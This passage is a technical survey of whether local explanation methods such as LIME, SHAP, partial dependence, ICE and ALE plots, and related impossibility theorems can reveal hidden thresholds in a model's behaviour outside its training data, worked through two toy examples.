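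Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, drop the weighting and control the neighbourhood through the sampling width alone. Applied to Example A at x1 = 5, their method gives:

| Sampling width | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples beyond 8, out of 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 67 | 159 |
| Fitted slope | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| R² of the fit | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The slopes and R² are the values for very large samples. The slopes equal SmoothGrad's expected values from the previous section, so they have the same ambiguity between a jump and a gentle rise.

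With 1,000 samples and a width of 1, there is a 26% chance that no sample lies beyond 8. If none does, the slope is 0.020 and the fit is perfect. Repeating the procedure with new random samples would give a perfect fit in some runs and a poor one in others, which is a sign that something lies at the edge of the neighbourhood.

In Example B, if the high output continues past the feature limits, a width of 3 around (5, 5) puts about 25 of 1,000 samples in the region where both features exceed 8. Both slopes are then +0.008, while the default version's coefficients were −0.007. The signs differ because a slope measures how the output changes as a feature increases, while a default coefficient compares the explained input's bin with all other bins.

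### Choosing the bandwidth

Garreau and von Luxburg found that the bandwidth can change the content of an explanation as well as the size of the region it covers. In the default version of LIME, all coefficients shrink to zero as the bandwidth does, and they level off when it is large. In between, they can change sign. In an experiment on wine data, they used LIME to explain a *kernel regressor*, a model that adds up smooth bumps, with 100 repetitions of 1,000 samples each. The coefficient of one of the first four features was negative for some bandwidths and positive for others.

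The number of bins can have an equally strong effect. For a linear model, the coefficient is the true slope multiplied by the difference between the average value in the explained input's bin and the average of the other bins. This difference can be zero when the number of bins is odd and the input lies in the middle one. In an experiment with ten features spread evenly between −10 and 10, changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero. Five bins also give a coefficient of 0 in Example A at x1 = 3, although the output rises throughout the training range.

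In the default version of LIME, the bandwidth doesn't affect the coefficients for a linear model. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that it does if the weights depend on ordinary distance. The paper applies LIME to the function 10·x1 − 10·x2 in a ten-feature space. With a bandwidth of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. With a bandwidth of 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared, although both features matter equally. If a LIME explanation omits a feature, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it.

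Very small bandwidths cause a different failure when LIME samples widely and then applies weights. Gaudel and colleagues explained a random forest trained on wine data and, at a bandwidth of 0.1, got a coefficient of zero for every feature. Nearly all the weight was on the explained input, so the regression had nothing to fit. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, found a second cause. LIME's regression penalises large coefficients, and when the weights are tiny, this penalty dominates and pushes the coefficients towards zero.

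No accepted rule exists for choosing the setting. *BayLIME* (2020) describes the best available strategy as trying several values and checking whether the explanations make sense. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) likewise found no widely accepted criterion.

OptiLIME chooses the neighbourhood width automatically. Visani and colleagues observed on a one-feature example that a wider neighbourhood makes the explanation more stable between runs but lowers R², so their method looks for the largest width that still reaches a chosen R². They chose 0.9 for a model of mortality risk based on the medical records of 14,407 people. Gaudel and colleagues also recommend using R² to guide the choice of width. In their tests on star-brightness curves, the neighbourhood with the highest R² also gave the explanation that best matched the parts of the curve the model used.

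These rules are sensible for describing a model near one input, but they make a threshold harder to find. In Example A, the largest width up to 10 that gives an R² of at least 0.9 is about 0.79. At that width, only one in 14 runs of 1,000 samples includes a sample beyond 8. The rule shrinks the neighbourhood until the jump is outside it. Someone looking for a threshold should instead widen the neighbourhood until the fit breaks down.

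### What the fit score reveals

A poor fit can be a very sensitive sign of a jump within the sampled area. In Example A with a width of 1, if one of 1,000 samples lies beyond 8, R² falls from 1 to about 0.58, while the slope only moves from 0.020 to 0.022. R² falls so far because the output varies little elsewhere, so one error of 0.6 accounts for much of the total variation.

An average error in absolute terms can hide the same jump. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) splits the average error over a neighbourhood into the error in one part and the error in the rest, each multiplied by the probability of a sample falling there. At a width of 1, the region beyond 8 has a probability of 0.00135, so a squared error of about 0.35 there adds only 0.0005 to the average. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.02, which looks small for an output between 0 and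 1.

A low R² has many other causes, though, including curvature and the binning in LIME's default version. On the straight part of Example A, default LIME has an R² of about 0.7, because binning turns the inputs into ones and zeros, which can't follow a slope. Decision trees are an extreme case, since every split is a jump. Gaudel and colleagues compared models trained on a diabetes data set, choosing the best neighbourhood for each. The average R² was 1.00 for logistic regression, 0.97 for a small neural network and 0.46 for a decision tree. An R² of 0.46 for a tree is therefore not evidence of a jump in an uncovered region.

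The individual errors are more informative than the score. In the run with one sample beyond 8, the fitted line misses that sample by about 0.59 and nearly all the others by less than 0.01. Sorting the samples by error requires no extra queries and shows where the unusual output occurred. One can then check whether there is any training data nearby.

A good fit gives no information about the model outside the sampled area. At a width of 0.5, the fit in Example A has an R² of 1 whether or not there is a threshold at 8. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that users report a local R² together with the distribution of the artificial inputs and the region where the explanation is valid. For Example A, such a report would show a perfect fit for x1 between roughly 3.5 and 6.5, so readers would at least see where the explanation stops being valid.

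### Variants of LIME

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many extensions that try to make LIME more faithful or more stable. Some report how uncertain an explanation is. BayesLIME, from *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), does this by replacing the ordinary regression with a Bayesian one, which gives each coefficient a credible interval, a range that probably contains its value. In a test on a piecewise function with known attributions, explanations with narrower intervals tended to be more accurate.

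The interval only reflects uncertainty about the sampled neighbourhood. With a width of 0.5 in Example A, all samples lie on a straight line, so the interval around 0.020 is extremely narrow. Some evidence suggests that the intervals can also be too narrow when samples are limited. *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (2023) adapted BayesLIME to a fixed data set and found that its intervals contained the right value at most 80% of the time unless they were impractically wide. The paper notes that this comparison is imperfect because BayesLIME assumes unlimited queries.

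Other variants change the sampling, often by moving it closer to the explained input or to the data. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports a test on artificial data with a tree-like structure, in which LIME often selected features that did not matter locally. For one leaf, sampling ten times closer recovered the features that did matter. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes two further designs. GLIME builds the weighting into the sampling distribution, as S-LIME does. DLIME uses no artificial inputs and fits the surrogate to a cluster of nearby training points. This makes its explanations identical from run to run, but it also means that DLIME never queries the model in an uncovered region, so it would miss the thresholds in both Examples A and B.

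A more flexible surrogate can capture a jump that a straight line would smooth out. HF-LIME, from *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), samples within a ball around the input and fits a curve made of straight pieces joined at hinges. On two data sets and three types of classifier, its errors were significantly smaller than those of LIME and of LEMON, another variant. Two hinges close together can reproduce a steep rise like the one in Example A, but only if the rise is inside the ball.

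*ABLE* (2025) is more promising for this purpose. It builds the surrogate from adversarial pairs, which are inputs close to each other that the model classifies differently. Finding a pair requires actively searching for a place where the prediction changes, and the pair then marks a point on the boundary. The search can still stop at a nearer boundary that is well supported by training data and never reach the hidden one.

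## Do Shapley values and feature-effect plots reach regions without data?

LIME reached the pocket in Example B because it draws each feature separately, which produces combinations that no training point has. Shapley values and feature-effect plots can also produce such combinations, by replacing some of one data point's feature values with another's. Some versions allow any combination, while others keep to those the data support, and researchers disagree about which is better. This choice can determine whether a method queries the model beyond a hidden threshold at all.

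### Two ways to leave a feature out

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its players. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies it to predictions. The players are the n features. The earnings of a group S of features are v(S), the model's average output when only the features in S have known values. The attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

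where the sum runs over all groups S that do not include i. This amounts to revealing the features one at a time, noting how much the average output changes when feature i's turn comes, and averaging over all possible orders. The attributions add up to the output at the explained input minus the model's average output.

A model needs a value for every feature, so v(S) depends on how one fills in the unknown ones. The *interventional* value function keeps the explained input's values for S and takes the rest from data points drawn at random:

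v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The *conditional* value function averages only over data points that have the same values for S as the explained input:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, describe the interventional inputs as splices of two data points. These splices generally lie off the *data manifold*, the part of input space where real data occur, while the conditional inputs stay on it. According to Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, people mainly use the interventional version because it is much simpler to estimate.

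### Example B at (9, 2)

Take the point (9, 2) in Example B, where x1 is high, x2 is low and the output is 0.2. With two features there are only four groups to consider:

| Known features | None | x1 | x2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional v(S) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Conditional v(S) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The only unusual entry is 0.26. To compute it, the interventional version fixes x1 at 9 and takes x2 from random training points. In 10% of them x2 exceeds 8, so 10% of the resulting points are in the corner square, where the model returns 0.8. The other 90% return 0.2, so the average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

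Revealing x1 first raises the average output by 0.06, and revealing it second changes nothing, so x1 gets an attribution of +0.03. Revealing x2 first changes nothing, and revealing it second lowers the average output by 0.06, so x2 gets −0.03. The attributions sum to zero because the output at (9, 2) equals the average output. The conditional version gives zero for both features because training points with x1 near 9 all have an output of 0.2.

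The model returns 0.2 on every training point, so the interventional values of ±0.03 can only come from inputs outside the data, and they show the pocket only faintly. The conditional values don't show it at all, whatever its height. Frye and colleagues point out that two models with the same outputs on the data always get the same conditional explanations. Example B and a model that always returns 0.2 are such a pair.

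The trace appears only at some inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. They also observe that the interventional values at an input depend only on the average output and on points that share at least one coordinate with that input. The vertical line through (9, 2) crosses the corner square, so the square affects the attributions there. Neither the vertical nor the horizontal line through (5, 5) crosses it, so both attributions there are zero. Attributions are non-zero at 20% of the training points. The attribution for x1 is +0.03 at half of these points and −0.03 at the other half, so its average over the data is zero and its average absolute value is only 0.006.

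Even where the trace appears, it is hard to interpret. Its size is half the pocket's height times the share of training points whose x2 is high enough to reach the pocket. A pocket of height 0.4 that started at x2 = 7 would therefore produce the same ±0.03 if 15% of the points lay above 7. If the model also had ordinary effects, the trace would be only part of a larger attribution. For example, if the output also rose by 0.02 per unit of x1 and the average x1 were 4, the slope alone would give x1 an attribution of 0.10 at (9, 2). The pocket would raise it to 0.13, which would not look suspicious.

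### What splicing can't reach

Neither version reaches Example A's threshold when the point being explained is a data point. Every query takes x1 from either that point or another training point, so x1 never exceeds 6. If the data are spread evenly, the average output is 0.26 and the attribution of x1 = 5 is 0.04, the same as for the straight line 0.2 + 0.02·x1. Adding more features doesn't help, because splicing only recombines feature values that already occur in the data.

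Explaining x1 = 9 gives 0.98 − 0.26 = 0.72, and explaining x1 = 5 against a single baseline of 9 gives −0.68. As with Integrated Gradients, though, querying the model once at 9 would have shown the same thing.

Splices also cannot reach some empty combinations of feature values. Suppose a pocket requires three features to exceed 8, and each training point has at most one feature above 8. A splice combines two data points, so it has at most two features above 8 and cannot fall in the pocket. The interventional attributions for the training points are therefore the same as they would be without the pocket.

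*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a *joint-marginal* variant that draws every unknown feature separately, so one query can mix values from many data points. The resulting inputs are even more unrealistic, yet the analysts in that study rated this variant the clearest of those they saw. In Example B, its average output with no features known is 0.206 instead of 0.2, because 1% of the separately drawn inputs land in the corner. The attributions at (9, 2) become +0.027 and −0.033, and even (5, 5) gets −0.003 for each feature. For the three-feature pocket, if each feature exceeds 8 in 10% of the data, a point with one high value gets an attribution of about 0.002 for that feature.

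A simple check is to compare the model's average output on these separate draws with its average output on the data. In Example B the two averages differ by 0.006. Such a difference is a reason to look at the individual outputs, but it doesn't prove there is a pocket, because ordinary interactions between correlated features also produce differences.

The conditional version's zeros also assume a known conditional distribution, which practitioners have to estimate. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) lists several approaches, including sampling the unknown features from a fitted multivariate normal distribution. This smooth distribution gives some probability to the empty corner. If it gave a 5% chance that x2 exceeds 8 when x1 is 9, the attributions at (9, 2) would be ±0.015. These nonzero values would come from an error in the estimate, and a better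 estimate would remove them.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

Feature-effect plots show how the output changes with a feature over its range. To draw a *partial dependence* plot of x1, one sets x1 to the same value in every data point, leaves the other features alone, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for a series of values. For N data points,

PD(z) = (1/N)·Σ f(z, the other features of data point i).

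An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot draws one curve for each data point. A partial dependence plot shows the average of these curves.

Both are closely related to interventional Shapley values. The partial dependence of x1 at 9 is the interventional v(S) with only x1 known. In Example B, the partial dependence is 0.20 up to x1 = 8 and 0.26 beyond. The step is in the right place but has a tenth of the real height, and the plot alone doesn't show whether all predictions rise by 0.06 or a few rise by much more.

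Nine out of ten ICE curves are flat at 0.2. The other 10% belong to data points with x2 above 8, and they jump from 0.2 to 0.8 when x1 passes 8. These curves show the full height of the pocket and its edge at x1 = 8, and their data points show which values of x2 are involved. Freiesleben and König point out more generally that global summaries such as partial dependence plots can be too coarse to show problematic details.

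A plot of ICE curves can miss a pocket if it shows only a sample of the curves. Hooker and Mentch (2019) mention in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that one can plot a random selection of curves when there are too many data points. In Example B, the chance that none of the plotted curves jumps is 35% with 10 curves and 0.5% with 50. But if only 1% of the data had x2 above 8, 50 curves would miss the jump 61% of the time, and the partial dependence would rise by only 0.006. Each curve also changes only one feature of a real data point. For the three-feature pocket above, every curve would be flat, because no data point has high values for the other two features.

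Plotting two features at once partly removes this limit. The two-feature partial dependence plot of Example B reproduces the model itself, so the corner appears as a square at 0.8. But with 50 values per feature and 1,000 data points, a two-feature plot takes 2.5 million queries, compared with 50,000 for a one-feature plot. Plotting all 435 pairs of 30 features would take about 1.1 billion queries.

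In Example A, whether the plot shows the jump depends on where it ends. The curve is a straight line between 0 and 6, but the formula also allows values such as x1 = 9. Extending the plot to 10 reveals the jump and requires computing only a few more values. In practice this is direct querying, and it only works if someone thinks to look beyond the data and knows how far to go.

### Accumulated local effects

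*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) introduces *accumulated local effects* (ALE) plots, which are designed to avoid these unsupported combinations. The conditional counterpart of partial dependence, which averages the outputs of data points whose x1 is close to the plotted value, also avoids them, but it mixes up the effects of correlated features. For example, if x1 and x2 rise together and only x2 affects the output, the plot for x1 still shows an effect.

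ALE plots avoid this problem by averaging changes in output instead of the outputs themselves. The procedure divides the observed range of x1 into bins. For each data point in a bin, it queries the model with x1 at the upper edge of the bin and again at the lower edge, leaving the other features alone, and takes the difference. It averages the differences within each bin and adds up these averages from left to right. A final shift centres the curve on zero. In symbols, before the shift,

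ALE(z) = Σₖ (1/nₖ)·Σᵢ [f(eₖ, other features of i) − f(eₖ₋₁, other features of i)],

where the outer sum covers the bins up to z, the inner sum covers the nₖ data points in bin k, and eₖ₋₁ and eₖ are the bin's edges.

In Example B, a data point adds a jump only if its x2 exceeds 8 and its bin reaches from its own x1 to beyond 8. Every data point with x2 above 8 has x1 at or below 7, so its bin would have to be wider than 1. With bins narrower than 1, every difference is zero and the ALE plot is flat.

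With wider bins, the pocket affects the ALE curve again. If a bin ran from 6 to 9 and 4% of its data points had x2 above 8, the curve would rise by 0.024 there. With a single bin for the whole range, it would rise by 0.06, the same as the partial dependence. *DALE* (2022) criticises ALE because wide bins produce artificial points far from the data. Apley's examples use bins that hold equal shares of the data, so bins are widest where data are scarce. *DALE* replaces the differences with slopes at the data points. In Example B these slopes are all zero, so its curve is flat for any bin width.

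ALE can't reach Example A's threshold either, because its bins end at the largest observed value. You can't extend an ALE plot further, as you can a partial dependence plot, because a bin beyond 6 contains no data points to average over. Two-feature ALE has the same problem in Example B, where narrow cells in the corner are empty.

ALE takes two queries per data point, however many bins there are. For 1,000 data points that is 2,000 queries, compared with 50,000 for a partial dependence plot with 50 values. ALE is also the standard recommendation when features depend on one another. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends partial dependence and ICE for independent inputs and calls ALE a robust alternative for correlated ones. An analyst who noticed that x1 and x2 are never both high and followed this advice would choose ALE, the only one of the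 three plots that does not show the pocket.

### The case against querying a model where it has no data

ALE misses the pocket by design, because predictions where there are no data can distort an effect plot. In Apley's main example, x1 and x2 were almost equal in all 200 data points, and the true output was x1 + x2². A decision tree with 100 leaves fitted these data well, but its partial dependence plot for x1 was much too high at low values of x1, because it included combinations of low x1 and high x2, where there were no data and the tree returned large values. The ALE plot was close to the true effect. When Apley added noise and trained 50 neural networks on fresh data sets, many of the partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to be useful, while the ALE plots stayed close to the true effect.

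Hooker and Mentch found the same problem in *permutation importance*, which shuffles one feature's values among the data points and measures how much the model's error grows. They simulated an output that was a weighted sum of ten features, so the correct ranking was known. When two of the features, x1 and x2, had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked them above other features with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. Linear models kept the correct ranking. Hooker and Mentch blame extrapolation, because shuffling x1 creates points far from the data, where the predictions of forests and networks have little to do with the true function. Their example is a model that includes both gender and pregnancy, for which shuffling would produce as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

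Frye and colleagues reported similar errors for Shapley values. They generated 10,000 points, each with 20 features that were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features read the opposite value. A model for detecting outliers separated them perfectly from ordinary points, so a correct explanation of an outlier should have given the five largest attributions to those five features. The interventional version failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional version failed far less often. The errors came from splicing, which mixes features from points with different hidden values and so makes ordinary points look like outliers.

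They call the general problem "garbage-in-garbage-out", because a model's output where it had no training data is no basis for explaining its output where it did. They also warn that someone can exploit the model's behaviour off the data to make these explanations misleading.

All of these experiments judge an explanation by the process that generated the data or by how the model treats real data points, and the criticism is convincing by that standard. But Apley's tree did return large values in the empty corner, so the partial dependence plot was right to include them if the aim was to describe the tree. Frye and colleagues found that the model's outputs on spliced inputs had a very different distribution from its outputs on real data. They present this as the source of the errors, but someone looking for hidden thresholds would treat it as a finding.

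### The case for staying true to the model

The opposing camp's argument is about features that the model doesn't use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the example f(x1, x2) = x1, where both features are 0 or 1 and x2 usually equals x1. Suppose the two features are equal 90% of the time. At (1, 1), the interventional attributions are 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2. The conditional attributions are 0.3 and 0.2, which gives x2 credit for helping to predict x1 even though changing x2 never changes the output.

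*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that the conditional version is conceptually wrong for this reason. It draws on causal theory, which distinguishes observing that a feature has some value from setting it to that value. An attribution should describe what happens when we set the model's inputs, and the interventional version does this.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. In one experiment, a model predicted loan defaults, and simulated applicants had their highest-ranked features set to average values. This lowered the predicted risk far more when the features were ranked by interventional values. In another, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and ranking by conditional values recovered more of those genes. The model used only some genes from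 each correlated group, and the conditional values spread credit to the others. Chen and colleagues call the interventional version "true to the model" and the conditional one "true to the data". They consider the interventional version best for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

Freiesleben and König disagree with that last step. They grant that querying a model away from the data can help with debugging, but they believe most explanations are about regions where the model is at least supposed to be competent, and that an explanation becomes very hard to interpret outside those regions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a more recent overview, recommends the interventional version for debugging and discovering mechanisms, and the conditional version for measuring how well features predict under the observed data.

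*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious faults in both versions, because the conditional one needs an additional model of how the features relate and the interventional one extrapolates. Neither version is simply a corrected form of the other. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that replacing ordinary shuffling with a conditional version changes what an importance score means. Some researchers seek a compromise that keeps the interventional calculation but allows only inputs on the data manifold. In Example B, this would exclude the corner and return the attributions to zero.

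### If the hidden threshold is the target

Example B helps settle the disagreement, because the two sets of attributions at (9, 2) are correct answers to different questions. Zero is the right answer for someone asking which features explain differences between real cases, since the model treats all real cases alike. A reader who wants to know what the model would do with a case that has both features high learns nothing from those zeros, but gets at least a hint from the ±0.03.

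For that second purpose, the objection to extrapolation is much weaker, because the erratic behaviour that makes off-data queries a poor guide to the world is what one is looking for. Hooker and Mentch themselves note a drawback of avoiding extrapolation, which is that a model with a threshold far from the observed data will have small gradients at every observed point even though its predictions vary widely.

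However, an attribution can be true to the model and still miss a threshold. A feature the model never uses always gets an interventional attribution of zero, but a feature it does use can also get zero, as both do at (5, 5). Averaging can also obscure the pocket. With a baseline of 100 data points, explaining (9, 2) requires about 10 queries inside the pocket, each of which returns 0.8, but the resulting attribution is only 0.03. As with LIME, the individual outputs show the pocket far more clearly than the explanation does.

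Hooker and Mentch's way of drawing ICE curves suits this purpose well, although they developed it to discourage extrapolation. They draw each curve as a solid line where the data support it and as a broken line elsewhere. In Example B, a tenth of the curves would be solid up to x1 = 7 at most, then broken, including at the jump at x1 = 8. A reader would see both the jump and the lack of data around it. Cutting off the broken parts would make every curve flat. It is difficult to decide where the solid part should end. Hooker and Mentch knew the distribution of their simulated data, but with real data one has to estimate it.

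## Can explanations of single predictions ever rule out a hidden threshold?

An explanation rules out a hidden threshold only if no model with such a threshold would give the same prediction and the same explanation. For the gradient, a counterexample is easy to build. Take

p(x1) = 0.2 + 0.02·x1,

q(x1) = p(x1) + 7.5·max(0, x1 − 7.96) − 7.5·max(0, x1 − 8.04),

where the terms added in q are the pair of ReLU units from the first section. At x1 = 5, both functions return 0.30 and have a slope of 0.02. At x1 = 9, p returns 0.38 and q returns 0.98.

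No method that queries the model only between 0 and 7.96 can tell p from q, because the two are identical there. For inputs in the training range, such methods include default LIME, as well as SHAP and Integrated Gradients with baselines in that range. Other researchers have proved more general limits, some of which also apply when a method queries the model beyond the threshold.

### Every explanation has a neighbourhood

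*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common explanation methods all fit a linear model to the complex one in some neighbourhood of the explained input. For example, SmoothGrad uses a cloud of noisy copies of the input, the plain gradient uses that cloud shrunk to a point, and Integrated Gradients uses the path from the baseline to the input.

They then prove that no explanation fits well in every neighbourhood. Let G be the set of simple models that can serve as explanations, and let

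d(f, G) = min over g in G of [max over x of the error of g at x].

The theorem states that, however well an explanation fits in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d(f, G), the largest error of the best simple model in G. The explanation is itself a member of G, and every member has an error at least this large at some input. Any neighbourhood containing that input therefore satisfies the theorem.

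In Example A, d for straight lines is an absolute error of about 0.29, because any line has to pass between the low outputs just before 8 and the high outputs just after. Extending the explanation at x1 = 5 gives the line p, which is wrong by about 0.6 beyond the threshold.

The theorem doesn't show where the bad neighbourhood is, and calculating d requires knowing the whole model. Between 0 and 6, Example A is nearly a straight line, so d calculated over that range alone is nearly zero. If a model is linear everywhere, d is exactly zero, and Han and colleagues note that one explanation can then describe it completely. A gradient would rule out a hidden threshold in that case, but knowing that the model is linear would already rule it out.

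### Attributions with a distant baseline

SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the explained input with a baseline that may lie far away, so they might seem better placed to register a distant change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this does not make them reliable. Their result covers every attribution method with two properties:

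- *Completeness*, already met with Integrated Gradients: the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline distribution.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ), the attribution of feature j is the one that fⱼ would get on its own.

Together these two properties imply φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)] for any such sum. SHAP has both, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough.

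The theorem treats reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. Pick a feature and an interval of radius δ around its value in the explained input. Then pick two behaviours the model might show on that interval, g₀ and g₁, such as a straight line and a line with a jump. A user sees the attribution φ and answers "g₁" with probability T(φ). The *specificity* is the lowest chance of a correct answer among all models that follow g₀, and the *sensitivity* is the lowest chance among all models that follow g₁:

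specificity = min over g₀ models of [1 − T(φ)], sensitivity = min over g₁ models of T(φ).

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for every rule T. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "g₁" with a fixed probability τ has specificity 1 − τ and sensitivity τ, which already reaches this limit. In the worst case, then, no way of reading the attribution beats guessing.

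The proof assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the interval. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that follow g₀ or g₁ inside the interval and continue piecewise linearly outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

The main step is to construct a model that follows a given behaviour g on the interval and has a given attribution φ, for any choice of g and φ. With one feature, the attribution is the output at the explained input minus the average output over the baseline. Following g on the interval fixes the output at the explained input and part of the average. Outside the interval, the model continues as a line with slope β, and a suitable β gives the average needed for the attribution to equal φ. Doing this for both g₀ and g₁ produces two models with the same attribution. If g₀ and g₁ agree at the explained input, the two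 models also make the same prediction there.

When x1 = 5 is explained using a baseline spread evenly from 0 to 10, which extends past the threshold, the line p gets an attribution of 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. Example A gets 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12, which looks like a sign of the jump. But we can bring this attribution to 0 by changing Example A only beyond 9, which leaves the interval from 1 to 9 unchanged, including the jump at 8. Changing the slope beyond 9 by b changes the average output by 0.05·b, so with b = −2.4 the average falls by 0.12 and the attribution becomes 0, the same as for the straight line.

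This altered model returns −1.40 at x1 = 10, which makes no sense as a risk score, but the theorem doesn't require outputs between 0 and 1. For SHAP, it is also easy to find versions that stay in that range. For example, raising p by 0.2 between 8 and 9 and lowering it by 0.2 between 9 and 10 creates two thresholds and leaves the attribution at 0. It is also possible to infer a threshold where none exists. The function p(x1) + 0.15·max(0, x1 − 6) rises gradually to 1.00 at x1 = 10 and has no sharp transition, yet its attribution at x1 = 5 is −0.12, the same as in Example A.

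### Where the gradient does better

In another task that Bilodeau and colleagues describe, the user must decide whether moving one feature by up to δ changes the output by more than δε or by at most δε/2, where ε is a chosen tolerance. The plain gradient always gives the right answer if δ is small enough. Complete and linear attributions may do no better than guessing, however small δ is, because they also depend on outputs at the baseline.

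However, in their proof, δ depends on the model, and no single δ works for all models if the set of models is rich. For any δ, a constant model has the same gradient at the input as a model that is flat there but jumps at a distance of δ/2, although the correct answers for the two models differ. In Example A at x1 = 5, δ can be almost 3, but the gradient is not enough to determine this limit.

Another of their results considers the average over a set of very simple models instead of the worst case. The models are f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from the standard normal distribution, and the explained input is x = 1. If the baseline's average value of Xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models. For example, if n = 2, a = 1 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the slope at x = 1 is +1 but the attribution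 is −0.64.

The proof also assumes that the baseline's average is zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.9 instead, the signs disagree for only about 1% of the models. The attribution then compares two nearby inputs, much as a gradient does.

### How much does an explanation exclude?

Günther and colleagues ask more generally how far an explanation narrows down F, the initial set of models that someone considers possible. The prediction at x₀ reduces F to F_predict, the models that return the observed output there. The explanation reduces it further to F_explain, the models that also give the observed explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation *informative* if F_explain has a lower *Rademacher complexity* than F_predict.

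Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. Take n data points and flip a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the model in the set whose outputs match these labels best, and average its score over many repetitions:

Rₙ(F) = E[max over f in F of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·f(xᵢ)],

where σᵢ is the label of point xᵢ. A single model has complexity 0, because its matches and mismatches cancel out on average. A set of models with outputs between −1 and 1 that can fit any labels has complexity 1. The set containing only the constants −1 and 1 has complexity 0.5 for n = 2, since one of them fits perfectly when both coins agree and neither scores above 0 when they differ.

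Günther and colleagues prove results for four types of explanation. One type, the *anchor*, is a rule such as "x1 is above 8" together with its precision. The precision is the share of rule-satisfying data points that the model puts in the same class as the input being explained.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, any polynomial, or any differentiable function close to a straight line | linear with bounded coefficients, or a function with bounded slope and curvature |
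| Interventional SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth, or a function with a known Lipschitz constant |

The proofs of the failures all rely on having a rich set of models. For the gradient, one can bend any model in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ to give it the right slope there, without changing its outputs at the sampled data points. Seeing the gradient therefore doesn't make random labels harder to fit. Preventing this requires a limit on the curvature as well as the slope, because a model with limited slope can still change slope arbitrarily fast.

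Two kinds of explanation remain informative even for very rich sets, because they describe a whole region. One is an anchor with 100% precision that covers some of the data. The other is the nearest counterfactual, which guarantees that the class doesn't change at any shorter distance. In Example A, if outputs above 0.5 count as "high risk", the nearest counterfactual to x1 = 5 is at about 7.98. This rules out a change of class between 5 and 7.98 and locates the threshold. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical algorithms search for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

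### Informative explanations can still miss the gaps

Rademacher complexity depends only on the model's outputs at data points, so the model's behaviour where there is no data does not affect it. Most of the positive results also assume that the data cover the whole input space. An explanation can therefore be informative in this sense without ruling out a hidden threshold.

Example B is a decision tree with only two splits, one on each feature, so it is one of the shallow trees for which SHAP is informative when data cover the whole input space. But at (5, 5), SHAP gives attributions of zero for both Example B and the constant function 0.2, so these attributions do not rule out the pocket. Anchors can also miss it. In Example B, the rule "x1 is above 8" has a precision of 100% because every training point that satisfies it has an output of 0.2, but a fifth of the area the rule covers lies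 inside the pocket.

Günther and colleagues give an example with models that are constant on each cell of a grid. SHAP is informative if the data cover the whole grid, but not if the data lie only on the diagonal and the models have an average output of zero. In the second case, the cells off the diagonal can take whatever values produce the observed attributions without affecting any prediction on the data.

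Conversely, an explanation that is uninformative about real cases may still contain a trace of a hidden threshold. In Example B, the attributions of ±0.03 at (9, 2) rule out a model with a constant output of 0.2, whose attributions would be zero. The complexity measure does not count this, because that model and the one being explained agree on all the data. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, likewise found that their measures of faithfulness depend on the data distribution at test time.

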